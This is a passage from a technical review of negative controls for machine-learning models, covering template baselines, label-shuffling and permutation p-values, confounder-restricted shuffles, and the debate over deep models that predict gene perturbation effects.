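Here Y is the correct recording, B is the template, and α is the value at which the reference correlates with Y exactly as well as the prediction does. An α of 0.3 would mean that the prediction is as accurate as a mixture of 30 per cent recording and 70 per cent template. Of the 28 predictions, four for each recording, 21 had a negative α, so they were less accurate than the template. For the other seven, α was at most 0.04.

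All 28 predictions were also less similar to the template, B, than their matched references were. Vrancic and colleagues take this as a sign that the networks added variation that did not improve accuracy. However, only the size of the difference is informative, because no prediction can be more similar to B than its matched reference is. A correlation is the cosine of the angle between two sets of values after subtracting their means, and the reference lies in the same plane as Y and B. Among all outputs with the same correlation to Y, the reference has the highest possible correlation with B.

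A low α doesn't prove that a prediction contains no individual detail, because errors elsewhere can outweigh the correct detail. If a prediction P differs from the template B in ways unrelated to the speaker, its expected correlation with the recording Y is about r(P, B)·r(B, Y). Predictions from cine MRI correlated with the template at 0.97, so the expected scores were 0.72 for "a souk" and 0.64 for "a geese". The actual scores were 0.739 and 0.626, one higher and one lower. The calculation is rough because the 0.97 comes from a separate run on seven recordings that the researchers chose for listening. The study shows that these correlations are not evidence that the networks use the images, but it doesn't show that the networks ignore them.

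#### Comparisons that the template changes

The template's score on the same recordings ranged from 0.34 to 0.75, depending on how the researchers converted audio to a spectrogram. Stretching every recording to the same length raised it slightly, cutting out a window of fixed length lowered it, and keeping only frequencies from 40 to 1,000 Hz lowered it most. The correlations published in earlier studies span a much narrower range, so differences between them may come from the audio processing. For the same reason, the template's 0.745 cannot serve as a threshold for those studies. Each would need a template computed from its own data in its own format.

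Comparisons between inputs need the same care, because an input can gain correlation simply by moving the network's predictions closer to the template. Cine MRI had a higher correlation than tagged MRI in two orientations for 26 of 37 speakers on "a souk" and 31 of 41 on "a geese", but tagged MRI was significantly better on intelligibility for "a geese". Predictions from cine MRI were closer to the template than those from tagged MRI in one orientation (0.97 against 0.91).

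The networks did as well on patients as on healthy speakers, but so did the template, which used no information about the tongue. This result therefore doesn't show that the networks can cope with altered tongues.

### Keeping the label and removing the example

In some systems the label is the suspected shortcut, so the control has to keep it. Jindal, Pal and Chowdhury (2026), in *Instruction Distillation*, gave each training picture and its class to a language model that accepts images, and had it write a short set of identification rules for the picture. To classify a new picture, the model received the rules and class names of the most similar training pictures. The rules might describe what is visible in the training picture or repeat information the model already had about a class such as Bengal cats.

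The label-only control used the same prompt with the picture removed. Accuracy on a set of pet photographs was as follows:

| Number of instructions | Written from the label only | Written from picture and label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7172 | 0.7224 |
| 2 | 0.7922 | 0.8077 |
| 5 | 0.8072 | 0.8276 |
| 25 | 0.8023 | 0.8390 |

With no instructions, accuracy was 0.5286. One instruction written without a picture therefore provided about 97 per cent of the improvement, and two provided about 94 per cent. This does not show that the rules were useful, because both versions also contained the class names of similar pictures. Separating the effect of the names from that of the rules would require a version with the names alone.

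The picture's remaining advantage is small but consistent. With one instruction, it is 0.5 percentage points, less than the sampling error of about 0.7 points for an accuracy measured on 3,699 test pictures. But it appeared at every number of instructions, and also on a set of aircraft photographs, where it was 1.3 to 1.8 points.

Jindal and colleagues also found that, without the picture, 65.3 per cent of the instructions were identical to another instruction for the same class, compared with 1.7 per cent with it. They conclude that the picture makes the instructions more specific. The duplicates show that the picture changes the wording, but an unrelated picture might change it too. Less repetition could partly explain the larger advantage with 25 instructions on the pet photographs. Giving the model a different picture of the same class would keep the variety but remove the match between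 the picture and its rules.

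## Label-shuffling controls

Label shuffling keeps every label but attaches it to the wrong example. Researchers can shuffle the labels they give to a trained model, or train a new copy of the model on shuffled labels.

### Wrong labels at generation

Shuffling at generation leaves the model's weights unchanged:

1. Generate an output for each test item with its right label, and keep the random numbers z.
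2. Give every item a wrong label and generate again from the same z.
3. Score both sets of outputs against the real data for the right labels.
4. Repeat with other wrong labels and average the scores.

Reusing z matters because two outputs from different random numbers differ even if the model ignores its label. With the same z, a model that ignores its label returns the same output twice, so its score does not change. *BrainG3N* (2026), a generator of three-dimensional brain MRI, uses the same approach to show how an image changes when only the condition changes.

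A label-shuffling control should give every item a wrong label. If K labels are equally common, a random permutation leaves about one item in K with its correct label and shrinks the drop in score by the same fraction, which is half when there are two labels. Replacing each label with the next one in the list, and the last with the first, avoids this. Shifting by 1, 2, and so on up to K − 1 places gives each item every wrong label once.

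If the label is the model's only input, existing outputs can be paired with the wrong real data, and the result is the mismatched correlation. New outputs are necessary if the model also receives other information about the item, such as a scan of the same person at rest, because that input has to stay the same while the label changes.

### Retraining on shuffled labels

Shuffling in training requires a new model:

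1. Randomly reassign the labels among the training examples.
2. Train a new copy of the model from scratch, with the same settings.
3. Generate outputs for the true labels of the test items and score them against the real data.

The shuffle must reassign labels example by example. Renaming the labels, so that every 3 becomes a 5 throughout the training data, removes no information. A model trained on the renamed labels would learn the classes just as well but consistently return the wrong one. *ReplayLens* (2026), a study of how AI agents use past outcomes, shuffles labels separately within each of 192 blocks of training data and scores the result on unaltered test labels. It treats a global renaming as a different test.

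Renaming the labels can serve as a shuffle if the new names differ between parts of the data. *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026) trains a classifier to read a language model's internal states, using test scenarios that come in groups. It draws a separate renaming of the four labels for each group in the training data, retrains the classifier and scores it on the true labels, repeating this 1,000 times. Each label then has a consistent meaning within a group but not across groups.

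### Why the floors differ

The score to expect without correct labels depends on the procedure. A finished model with wrong labels has the same expected score as one with a constant wrong label:

ρ / √(ρ + β²(1 − ρ))

When a copy of the model is trained on shuffled labels, every label has the same mixture of classes, so the copy can at best learn the template, which scores √ρ. The table gives the expected scores for ρ = 0.6 with no noise and many labels.

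| β | Right labels | Wrong labels at generation | Retrained on shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.775 |
| 0.3 | 0.903 | 0.752 | 0.775 |
| 0.5 | 0.956 | 0.717 | 0.775 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.600 | 0.775 |

When labels are shuffled at generation, a model that uses its labels can score below the template, as it can with a constant label, because it adds details that belong to another label. Its score falls further the better it uses its labels. A score below the template in this control is therefore a sign of label use, not of a poor model.

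The fall again overstates how much the label helps. At a β of 0.3, wrong labels lower the score by 0.150, but the right labels improve on the template by only 0.128.

With few labels, the floor at generation is even lower. The specific parts average to zero over the labels, so with only two labels they are exact opposites. At a β of 0.3 with two labels, generating with the wrong label gives a score of 0.602 instead of 0.752.

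The floor for retraining can be lower than √ρ as well, because a large network can memorise shuffled labels. Kim, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Networks Trained on Natural Scenes Exhibit Gestalt Closure*, describe an image classifier with enough capacity to memorise random labels, although it cannot generalise from them. A generator that memorises returns something close to the average of the n training examples that happen to carry a label. This average contains leftover class differences and noise, and its score against noise-free real data is

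ρ / √(ρ + (1 − ρ + v)/n)

where v is the noise variance as a share of V(m) + V(s). Suppose that ρ is 0.6, each label has 22 examples, and the noise has ten times the variance of the specific part, so that v is 4. The score is then 0.67, well below the template's 0.775.

In tests of the magnetoencephalography generator of Csaky and colleagues, the copy trained on permuted labels scored 44 per cent and the copy with a single label scored 56 per cent, although neither had any information about which picture the person saw. Memorisation may help to explain the difference, because permuted labels, unlike a single label, give a network something false to memorise. Comparing a model only with its shuffled copy can therefore exaggerate the value of the labels, so the template's score should be reported as well.

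### From shuffles to a p-value

A single shuffled score does not show how much such scores vary by chance. The usual remedy is to shuffle N times and count the b shuffles that score at least as high as the right labels. The obvious estimate of the p-value, b/N, is too small. The right formula, as Phipson and Smyth explain in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (2010), is

p = (b + 1) / (N + 1)

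The correct labelling is one of the possible arrangements, so it adds one to both the numerator and the denominator of the p-value. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives the proof and the conditions under which the formula is exact.

With 100 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.0099, however strong the effect. With 999, the minimum is 0.001. *Reader–Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (2026), a study of the inner structure of language models, uses 999 draws and counts any draw that ties with the real result as evidence against it.

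Without this small correction, the p-value is b/N, and a test with 20 shuffles and a threshold of 5 per cent gives a false positive 9.5 per cent of the time. Phipson and Smyth also consider a study that tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each. Even if no gene has any effect, about 30 of them will have an estimated p-value of exactly zero, and correcting for the number of tests will leave those zeros unchanged.

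Small samples set a limit that more computing cannot lift. Two groups of five examples allow only 252 arrangements, so no one-sided p-value can be lower than 1/252, or 0.004. For a finished generator with one average output per label, the limit depends on the number of labels, because K outputs can be paired with K sets of real data in only K! ways:

| Labels | Possible pairings | Lowest p-value |
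|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 24 | 0.042 |
| 5 | 120 | 0.0083 |
| 7 | 5,040 | 0.0002 |

These counts include pairings that leave some labels in place. The p-value calculation must include these pairings, but the floor should exclude them. The shifts described above are an exception because they form a valid set for a test when combined with the correct labelling. However, that set has only K arrangements, so with seven labels the lowest possible p-value is 1/7, or about 0.14.

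Testing the outputs on more people does not raise these limits. With three labels, a generator whose outputs differ arbitrarily has a one in six chance of getting the best of the six pairings by luck, and it would then match the real data of every new person too. Retraining avoids this limit because it shuffles examples instead of labels, but each shuffle needs its own training run. A p-value of 0.05 requires at least 19 shuffled copies. The lowest possible p-value is 0.5 with one copy and 0.17 with five. *ReplayLens* uses five and treats them as descriptive.

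### Shuffling people, not recordings

A permutation test assumes that the shuffled items are independent. Ten recordings of one person are not, because they share that person's features.

Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019) show how much this matters in *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*. They trained classifiers to recognise Parkinson's disease from recordings people made on their phones. Recordings of the same person appeared in both training and test data, so a classifier could learn to recognise the person and recall the diagnosis. They scored the classifiers by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random patient above a random healthy person, where 0.5 is chance.

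The researchers shuffled the diagnoses by person, so that all of a person's recordings received the same new diagnosis in both the training and test data. This removes any link between disease and voice but keeps the link between each person and a diagnosis. With voice recordings from 22 people, the shuffled scores centred on 0.95 and the score with the true diagnoses fell in the middle of them, so the classifier was mostly recognising people. Shuffling each recording separately would have broken the link between person and diagnosis too. The shuffled scores would then have been close to 0.5, and the classifier would have seemed to detect the disease almost perfectly.

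The shuffled scores fell as the number of participants grew, because people were easier to recognise when there were fewer of them. Finger-tapping data from 22 people gave a better result than the voice recordings. The true score was in the upper tail of the shuffled scores, which is evidence of some sensitivity to the disease as well as to the person. *Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism* also shuffled each participant's recordings as a block. When recordings of the same participants were in both the training and test data, a classifier identified every participant correctly from their movements.

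A conditional generator whose label is a diagnosis has the same problem if the test recordings come from people in the training data, because it can learn what those particular patients' recordings look like. Keeping all of a person's data on one side of the train-test split prevents this.

When labels vary within a person, as task labels do, they can be shuffled within each person, but neighbouring recordings may still be alike. *Disruption of neural periodicity predicts clinical response after deep brain stimulation* studied patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder, who remained responders or non-responders for some time, so their labels stayed the same for long stretches. Besides shuffling the labels freely, the study shifted each patient's whole sequence of labels by a random amount, wrapping the end round to the beginning. This keeps the long stretches intact, whereas free shuffling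 breaks them up and so exaggerates the difference between true and shuffled scores.

### Faces generated from brain recordings

*EEGFaceSem* (Ma, Davis and colleagues, 2026) trains a conditional generator on shuffled labels as a control. Thirty people watched a rapid stream of artificial faces while electrodes recorded their brain activity. In each block, they looked for one attribute, such as blond hair or a smile. The researchers trained a classifier to predict from the recordings whether a face had the attribute, then combined its predictions across all participants who had seen the face.

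They then trained three versions of a face generator, one with the labels from the brain recordings, one with labels assigned by a person, and one with randomly permuted labels. To test each version, they took a face the generator had not seen and generated it twice, once with the attribute switched on and once with it off. An annotator who did not know which version had made the pair chose the image that showed the attribute better, or answered that the two were the same.

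| Labels in training | Intended image chosen |
|---|---|
| Permuted | 0.516 |
| From brain recordings | 0.747 |
| Assigned by a person | 0.825 |

The brain-derived labels thus gave about three quarters of the improvement from the true labels. They beat the permuted labels for all eight attributes, by between 0.075 and 0.375. The brain-derived and true labels did not differ significantly after correction, but eight attributes are too few to show that they work equally well. Ma and colleagues report 40 pairs per attribute and version in one place and 20 source faces in another. The gap of 0.23 between brain-derived and permuted labels is large for either sample size. A second annotator judged 480 of the pairs and agreed well with the first (a kappa of 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

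A template scores nothing on this test, which is an advantage over correlation. A generator that ignored the switch would return the same face twice, and the answer "same" counts as a failure. The permuted version's score near 0.5 therefore suggests that its two images usually differed, or that the annotator guessed instead of answering "same". If the images differed, the generator had linked some arbitrary change to the switch, as a network that memorises shuffled labels might.

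### A random condition that needs a definition

In *Brain-DiT*, Xia, Ye and colleagues (2026) report a similar comparison for a diffusion model of functional MRI, conditioned on a person's age, sex and diagnosis. They generated recordings for 200 imaginary people with autism and compared the group's average functional connectivity with that of real patients. The error was lower with this conditioning than with no conditioning or with a "random-conditioning" baseline.

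How to interpret this baseline depends on what was randomized. Shuffling ages, sexes and diagnoses would test whether the model uses the information in the correct labels. Replacing the condition with random numbers would give the model an input unlike any in training, which causes the problems described for constant labels. The baseline instead appears in the figure's caption as "random signal", which could mean noise that never passed through the model, and almost any generator would beat such noise.

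The comparison with unconditional generation has a different weakness. The model trained on many collections of scans, and an autism diagnosis may mostly indicate that a scan came from the one collection that recruited people with autism. Conditioning on the diagnosis could then lower the error because the model reproduces the effects of that collection's scanners. A stronger test would keep the random numbers, age and sex fixed, and replace the autism diagnosis with the label given to healthy participants in the same collection.

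### Shuffled labels in an EEG benchmark

Among these studies, *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (Zare, 2026) makes the most detailed use of shuffling, which it applies to classifiers. Zare tested large networks pretrained on many EEG recordings. Each network stayed fixed and turned new recordings into features, from which a simple classifier predicted a diagnosis or a seizure. For the control, Zare shuffled the labels 100 times and retrained the classifier each time. The table shows the results for two networks, REVE and BIOT. The number of shuffles that matched or beat the true score is calculated from the p-value.

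| Task and network | AUC, true labels | AUC, shuffled labels (mean ± SD) | Shuffles at least as high | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure or not, REVE | 0.793 | 0.502 ± 0.010 | 0 | 0.0099 |
| Alzheimer's or healthy, REVE | 0.860 | 0.507 ± 0.114 | 0 | 0.0099 |
| Alzheimer's or healthy, BIOT | 0.836 | 0.503 ± 0.073 | 0 | 0.0099 |
| Alzheimer's, frontotemporal dementia or healthy, REVE | 0.805 | 0.490 ± 0.068 | 0 | 0.0099 |
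| Alzheimer's or frontotemporal dementia, BIOT | 0.687 | 0.498 ± 0.090 | 1 | 0.0198 |
| Alzheimer's or frontotemporal dementia, REVE | 0.670 | 0.517 ± 0.106 | 9 | 0.0990 |

In the fourth row, the classifier chose among three answers instead of two.

Four rows share the lowest p-value that 100 shuffles allow, but the true score is 29 standard deviations above the shuffled mean for seizures and only 3 for REVE on Alzheimer's disease. A report should therefore also give the spread of the shuffled scores. 100 shuffles are also too few for the simplest correction for multiple testing. With six tests, it raises the lowest possible p-value from 0.0099 to 0.059, so no row could pass at 5 per cent.

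The spread for seizures is narrow partly because Zare shuffled the labels of individual four-second segments. Zare did this within each patient, since every patient in that dataset had recordings with and without a seizure. A seizure usually covers several neighbouring segments, and shuffling their labels freely breaks up these runs. The true spread is probably wider than 0.010, but hardly wide enough to explain a gap of 0.29. For the dementias, Zare shuffled the diagnoses of whole participants instead.

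The result in the last row was not significant. Nine of the 100 shuffles scored at least 0.670, so chance alone could plausibly produce such a score. With only 59 participants, the shuffled scores vary widely, so the failed test is not evidence that the classifier ignored the diagnoses. BIOT passed on the same task with almost the same score, so the different outcomes are no reason to think that the two networks differ. The failed test used one averaged set of features per participant, whereas REVE's main result on this task, 0.767, came from individual segments. Zare did not repeat the segment analysis with shuffled labels.

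Zare also reports a case in which shuffling labels in training barely changed the score. REVE was first adapted to European and American recordings with either correct or shuffled diagnoses, and a new classifier then used its features to recognise cognitive decline in Korean patients. The AUC was 0.8397 after adaptation with correct labels and 0.8392 with shuffled ones. The correct-label version had a longer training schedule, so the comparison is not clean, but it gives no sign that correct labels helped. The score stayed high because the final classifier still trained on true Korean diagnoses, and a shuffle tests only the training stage where it is applied.

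### What chance performance does not rule out

When shuffling the labels lowers a score to chance, researchers often take this as evidence against spurious correlations. *Confounder-aware foundation modeling for accurate phenotype profiling in cell imaging* (Papanastasiou, Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) describes a diffusion model trained on more than 13 million microscope images of cells treated with 107,289 chemical compounds. The researchers used the generated images to predict how a compound acts, with an AUC of up to 0.66. When they shuffled the labels in the scoring step, the AUC fell to between 0.49 and 0.51, and they concluded that the model "does not rely on spurious correlations".

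In *Inferring continuous cognitive traits from limited neuroimaging data*, Rashidi, Bain and colleagues (2026) train a network to compare the brain scans of two people and predict who did better on a test of spatial ability. During training, its error on new people fell with the true scores from one such test but rose with shuffled scores, even though the training error still fell. They similarly conclude that the network found a genuine anatomical signal "rather than artifact, memorization, or spurious correlations".

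Shuffling the labels can't rule out a confounder, because it breaks every link to the label, including the confounder's. Suppose the men in a sample did better on the spatial test and also had larger heads. A network that measured only head size would predict the true scores better than chance. With shuffled scores, its accuracy would fall to chance, as would that of a network that had learned a real relationship between anatomy and spatial ability.

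In Zare's study, a classifier that only had to tell which of two datasets a recording came from had an AUC of 1.000 with every network. After label shuffling, the average AUC was between 0.488 and 0.506. The datasets differ in country, equipment, processing and patients, so the original score may have nothing to do with disease, yet it passes the shuffling test as well as any score could.

The formulas lead to the same result for a generator. Let real data be m + s_c + u, where s_c is the label's real effect and u is the scanner's signature, with variances of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for the three parts. One generator has learned the real effect and returns m + s_c, while another uses the label only to identify the scanner and returns m + u. Both score 0.894 with the right labels and 0.671 with wrong labels from another scanner. If they are trained on fully shuffled labels instead, both score 0.775.

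Papanastasiou and colleagues' shuffle is even less specific, because it changed only the answers used in scoring and left the generator's inputs alone. A version of their model without correction for confounders, which had an AUC of 0.64 on the same task, would also have fallen to chance under this shuffle. The model's design is better evidence. The model receives the laboratory, batch and well position as separate inputs, and the researchers generated each compound's images under up to 100 combinations of them.

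Shuffling rules out correlations that arise by chance. *Local brain connectome parameters across the spectrum of clinical cognitive decline* selected the most informative brain regions out of many before classifying patients, which can pick out regions that fit the diagnoses by luck. The study therefore shuffled the diagnoses 1,000 times and repeated the whole analysis each time, including the selection. Shuffling is the right test for correlations that are spurious in the sense of being accidental. A correlation with the scanner is not accidental, and more data will not remove it.

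### Shuffling within levels of the confounder

The remedy is to shuffle labels only among examples that share the same value of the confounder. If a laboratory recorded several memory tasks on one scanner and several motor tasks on another, the memory labels change places only with each other, and so do the motor labels. The label no longer identifies the task but still identifies the scanner. In the example with variances of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, this separates the generators that the ordinary shuffle could not:

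| Output | Right label | Wrong label, other scanner | Wrong label, same scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| m + s_c | 0.894 | 0.671 | 0.671 |
| m + u | 0.894 | 0.671 | 0.894 |
| m + s_c + u | 1.000 | 0.600 | 0.800 |

The generator that uses only the scanner scores no worse when the wrong label comes from the same scanner. Retraining on shuffled labels can show how much of the improvement over the template comes from the scanner and how much from the task. A copy trained on labels shuffled within each scanner learns m + u and scores 0.894, and one trained on fully shuffled labels scores 0.775. If the original model scores 1, the scanner adds 0.119 to the score and the task adds 0.106.

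*Predictive modelling using neuroimaging data in the presence of confounds* (Rao, Monteiro and Mourao-Miranda, 2017) used this kind of shuffle for predictions from brain scans, with sex or scanning site as the confounder. *Using permutations to assess confounding in machine learning applications for digital health* (Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues, 2018) adapted it to measure how much a classifier had learned from the confounder. The classifiers in that paper detected Parkinson's disease from how people walk. The patients in the data were older than the healthy participants and included a larger share of women, and both age and sex affect walking.

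The researchers sorted participants into six groups by age and sex and shuffled the diagnoses within each group. The AUC with true diagnoses was above 0.81, but the shuffled scores centred on about 0.7 instead of 0.5, so much of the apparent ability to detect the disease came from age and sex. To estimate what remained, the researchers subtracted the mean within-group shuffled score from the true score, rescaled the difference by the ratio of the spreads of the scores from ordinary and within-group shuffling, and added it to 0.5. The result was about 0.66.

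The same shuffle can show whether a correction for confounding worked. After the researchers matched patients and healthy participants by age and sex, the restricted scores centred on 0.5, so the matching had worked. When they weighted the participants instead, the restricted scores fell but stayed clearly above 0.5.

The groups have to be fine enough that the confounder varies little within each one. When Chaibub Neto and colleagues divided age into only two bands, the restricted scores were much lower, because age still varied within each band and the shuffle broke part of its link to the disease. Four bands captured the link about as well as five. A confounder that nobody recorded cannot be used to define groups, and if every label has its own scanner, shuffling within a scanner leaves the labels unchanged.

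*Measuring the effects of confounders in medical supervised classification problems* (2019) raises a further objection. If 90 per cent of the people in one group are patients and 10 per cent in the other, shuffling within groups leaves 82 per cent of diagnoses correct. A classifier can still learn the disease from these labels, so the restricted scores stay high even if the supposed confounder has no effect on the recordings. The method would then wrongly identify a harmless variable as a confounder. It works best when each group contains a fair mixture of labels. The share of labels that a shuffle leaves correct is easy to compute and worth reporting.

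### Keeping everything but the pairing

Shuffling can also change properties of the data besides whether the labels are correct. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), which examines how language models explain their own answers, shuffled the answer options separately for each training item. The shuffled data contained many more distinct pairs of options than the real data, and the study reports that it did not control for this difference.

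A generator with a compound label, such as a drug and a dose, has the same problem. Shuffling drugs and doses separately creates combinations that no one tested. Shuffling each drug together with its dose keeps the real combinations.

A nuisance-matched permutation extends this idea by holding fixed any property that might affect the score and breaking only the pairing between label and example. *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) used one when training a language model on another model's one-word answers. The control kept the same words and the same balance of easy and hard examples, but attached the words to different prompts. On a programming test, the model trained on the true pairs scored 51.22 per cent and the matched control scored 45.88. An ordinary shuffle gave 46.19, so the additional matching hardly changed the result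 in this case.

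## The dispute over models that predict gene perturbations

Biologists can switch off a gene in living cells, or turn it up, and measure how active the other genes become. Testing every gene and every pair of genes would cost too much, so researchers train models to predict the results. The label names the perturbed gene or pair, and the output is the cell's expression profile, which gives the activity of several thousand genes. Single-cell measurements are noisy, so most studies compare predictions with the average of all cells that had the same perturbation.

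In the usual test, the model predicts the effects of perturbing genes that were not perturbed in the training data. A name alone would be useless for such a gene, so the model needs a description of it, such as its entries in the Gene Ontology, a catalogue of what genes do. In an easier test, the model predicts the effect of perturbing two genes together after training on perturbations of each gene alone.

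Different perturbations have partly the same effect, for example because many of them slow cell division. A measured profile is therefore

x = x₀ + d + s_c + e

where x₀ is the profile of untreated control cells, d is the response that all perturbations share, s_c is the response specific to gene c, and e is noise. The template is x₀ + d, the average perturbed cell.

The template's score depends on what one subtracts before correlating. Suppose there is no noise and the variances across genes are 100 for x₀, 1 for d and 3 for s_c. On the raw profiles, the template scores 0.985 and even the control profile scores 0.981, because genes differ from each other in expression far more than perturbation changes them. The field's standard score, Pearson delta, subtracts the control profile from both prediction and measurement. This removes x₀ but not d, so the template still scores 0.50. The residual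 correlation instead subtracts the average perturbed cell, which removes both x₀ and the shared response d.

Early comparisons left this template out. GEARS is a neural network that uses the Gene Ontology to predict the effects of perturbing unseen genes. For single-gene perturbations, Roohani, Huang and Leskovec (2024), in *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS*, compared it with CPA (an older deep learning model), a prediction of no change, and a method that spreads a gene's effect through a gene regulatory network. A prediction of no change includes x₀ but not d, so a model can beat it by learning only the shared response.

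### Simple baselines against deep models

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested seven deep models: GEARS, CPA and five foundation models (scGPT, scFoundation, scBERT, Geneformer and UCE). Foundation models learn from large collections of cells before any training on perturbations. scBERT, Geneformer and UCE were not designed for this task, so the researchers added a linear step to turn the models' internal representations into profiles.

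For pairs of genes, they used the Norman dataset, in which biologists turned up 100 single genes and 124 pairs in a cancer cell line called K562. The models trained on all the single genes and half of the pairs, and the other 62 pairs served as the test. The main baseline adds the two measured single effects:

ŷ_AB = y_A + y_B − x₀

All seven models had a substantially higher error than this sum. The error was the distance between predicted and measured values over the 1,000 most active genes. Pearson delta and other selections of genes gave the same overall result.

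The additive baseline uses both labels, so losing to it does not prove template collapse. The models' outputs are stronger evidence. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found that scGPT, UCE and scBERT predicted the same value for most genes regardless of the perturbation, while the outputs of GEARS and scFoundation varied across perturbations much less than the measured profiles did. β was therefore close to 0 for the first three models and probably well below 1 for the other two.

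The researchers also looked for interactions, where perturbing two genes together has a different effect from the sum of their separate effects. They found 5,035 among 124,000 combinations of gene pair and measured gene. No model detected them better than a baseline that predicts no change. This baseline does better than one might expect because its predictions differ most from the sum where the single effects are large, and they always imply that the joint effect is smaller than the sum. Such "buffering" accounted for 2.3 per cent of the measured values, compared with 0.6 per cent for effects larger than the sum.

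For unseen single genes, they used data on K562 cells and on a second cell line, RPE1. The baselines were the average of the training perturbations, b, and a linear model:

Y ≈ G·W·Pᵀ + b

Each row of G describes a measured gene, each row of P describes a perturbed gene, and training fits W. When W is zero, the model returns the template, so everything it learns about the label is in the first term. No deep model consistently beat either baseline. *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025) also found that a simple baseline beat the best deep models.

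One linear model consistently beat all the other methods. It took its descriptions P from perturbations in another dataset, usually of the other cell line. The data therefore contain predictable effects specific to each gene, and the average is not the best possible prediction. But this model had an advantage, because its description of a test gene came from measurements of what perturbing that gene does in other cells.

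### The response that all perturbations share

Three weeks after that study appeared in print, *Systema* (Viñas Torné, Wiatrak and colleagues, 2025) reported a similar result on ten datasets. Predicting the average perturbed cell gave a higher Pearson delta than GEARS, scGPT and CPA for unseen single-gene perturbations in every dataset.

To explain this, they measured how closely the direction of each perturbation's shift from the control cells matches that of the average shift. The mean cosine similarity was 0.76 in the Adamson dataset, 0.50 in Norman and 0.32 in the K562 data. This value is close to the Pearson delta that the average perturbed cell would score as a prediction, because a correlation is a cosine similarity computed after centring. Across the ten datasets, the mean similarity correlated at 0.95 with the score of GEARS and 0.91 with that of scGPT, as expected if both models'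 predictions stay close to the average perturbed cell.

Some of the shared response is real biology. Among RPE1 cells, 46 per cent of perturbed cells were in the phase before DNA copying, compared with 25 per cent of controls, because these cells tend to stop dividing when their chromosomes are damaged. The choice of genes also contributes, because the Adamson and Norman screens each concentrated on genes from a few related processes, and perturbing such genes tends to have similar effects. A model should reproduce this shared response, but it can do so without using the label.

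Another part may come from the control cells. *Diversity by Design* (Mejia, Miller and colleagues, 2025) shows that the average perturbed cell scores higher when the control average is biased or based on few cells. Pearson delta subtracts the same control average from the prediction and the measurement, so any error in that average appears in both and makes them look more alike. In the example above, a control error with a variance of 1 raises the template's score from 0.50 to 0.63. Measuring more control cells reduced the problem, but additional cells helped less beyond about 1,000.

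So both groups use the average perturbed cell as the reference instead. With this change, Viñas Torné and colleagues found that all the methods they tested scored low on unseen single genes, with scGPT slightly ahead. They also report centroid accuracy, which measures whether a prediction is closer to the real average for its own gene than to the averages for other genes. The models scored barely higher than the average perturbed cell on this measure.

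scGPT did better on some groups of genes, such as those that code for parts of the ribosome, which builds proteins. It could also partly separate perturbations that destabilise chromosomes from those that do not, with an AUC of 0.73. Such results show some use of the label, though knowing which group a gene belongs to might be enough to produce them.

The new reference has drawbacks. Palla points out in *Virtual Cell Perturbation Metrics Reloaded* that an average over all perturbations includes the test data, while an average over the training perturbations changes with every split, so scores from different splits are hard to compare.

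### A few changed genes among thousands

Squared error does not use a reference, so changing the reference does not fix it. Mejia and colleagues attribute its fault to what they call signal dilution. According to *Needles in the Haystack* (2026), only a tiny fraction of genes changes meaningfully, so an average prediction is right for most genes and wrong for the ones that matter. When Mejia and colleagues took the average perturbed cell and corrected its values for the 25 most affected of 8,192 genes, ordinary squared error changed much less than a weighted version did.

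Their weights favour the genes that distinguish one perturbation from the rest. For each gene, they compute a t-score between cells with this perturbation and all other perturbed cells. They take its absolute value, rescale the results to run from 0 to 1, square them and make them sum to 1. With weights w_i, the weighted squared error is

Σ w_i (x_i − x̂_i)²

where x_i is the measured average for gene i and x̂_i the prediction. A second score, a weighted R², works on deviations from the average perturbed cell. Write Δ_i for the measured deviation, Δ̂_i for the predicted one and Δ̄ for the weighted mean of the measured ones:

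R² = 1 − Σ w_i (Δ_i − Δ̂_i)² / Σ w_i (Δ_i − Δ̄)²

The template predicts no deviation, so its R² is 1 − ΣwΔ² / (ΣwΔ² − Δ̄²), which can't be above zero.

To check these scores, they used three predictions of known quality. The control profile was the negative baseline, and the average perturbed cell, which doesn't depend on the label, was the null baseline. The positive baseline was a technical duplicate, made by splitting the cells with one perturbation into halves and using one half to predict the other. A sound metric should rank the duplicate first. On the Replogle dataset, ordinary squared error ranked it last. Adding the weights corrected the order.

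The weighting may make the duplicate look somewhat better than it should. By chance, some genes look strongly affected, and if the t-scores come from all the cells of a perturbation, the data from both halves help determine which genes get high weights when the halves are compared. The weighting also penalizes a model only slightly for predicting changes in genes that did not change, because those genes have low weights.

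Mejia and colleagues then retrained GEARS with the weighted error as its loss. On pairs from the Norman dataset, the median weighted R² rose from −0.068, about the level of the template, to 0.555, close to the duplicate. The variation in predictions across perturbations also became much more like that in the real data, and the unweighted Pearson correlation over the affected genes improved. For unseen genes in the Replogle dataset, the gain was smaller, and GEARS outperformed the average only for the 5 per cent of perturbations with the most affected genes.

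This is good evidence that the loss caused much of the collapse. It does not address the benchmark of Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues on pairs, because the comparison leaves out the additive baseline, which the deep models had failed to beat.

### Why an average can beat a second measurement

The duplicate's last place has a simple explanation. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AmbiModBench*, work it out for a mixture of the template m and a second measurement q. Let S be the squared size of the specific response, V_q the noise in q, and V_y the noise in the measurement used for scoring. The mixture m + a(q − m) has the expected squared error

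E(a) = (1 − a)²·S + a²·V_q + V_y

Setting the derivative, −2(1 − a)·S + 2a·V_q, to zero gives

a* = S / (S + V_q)

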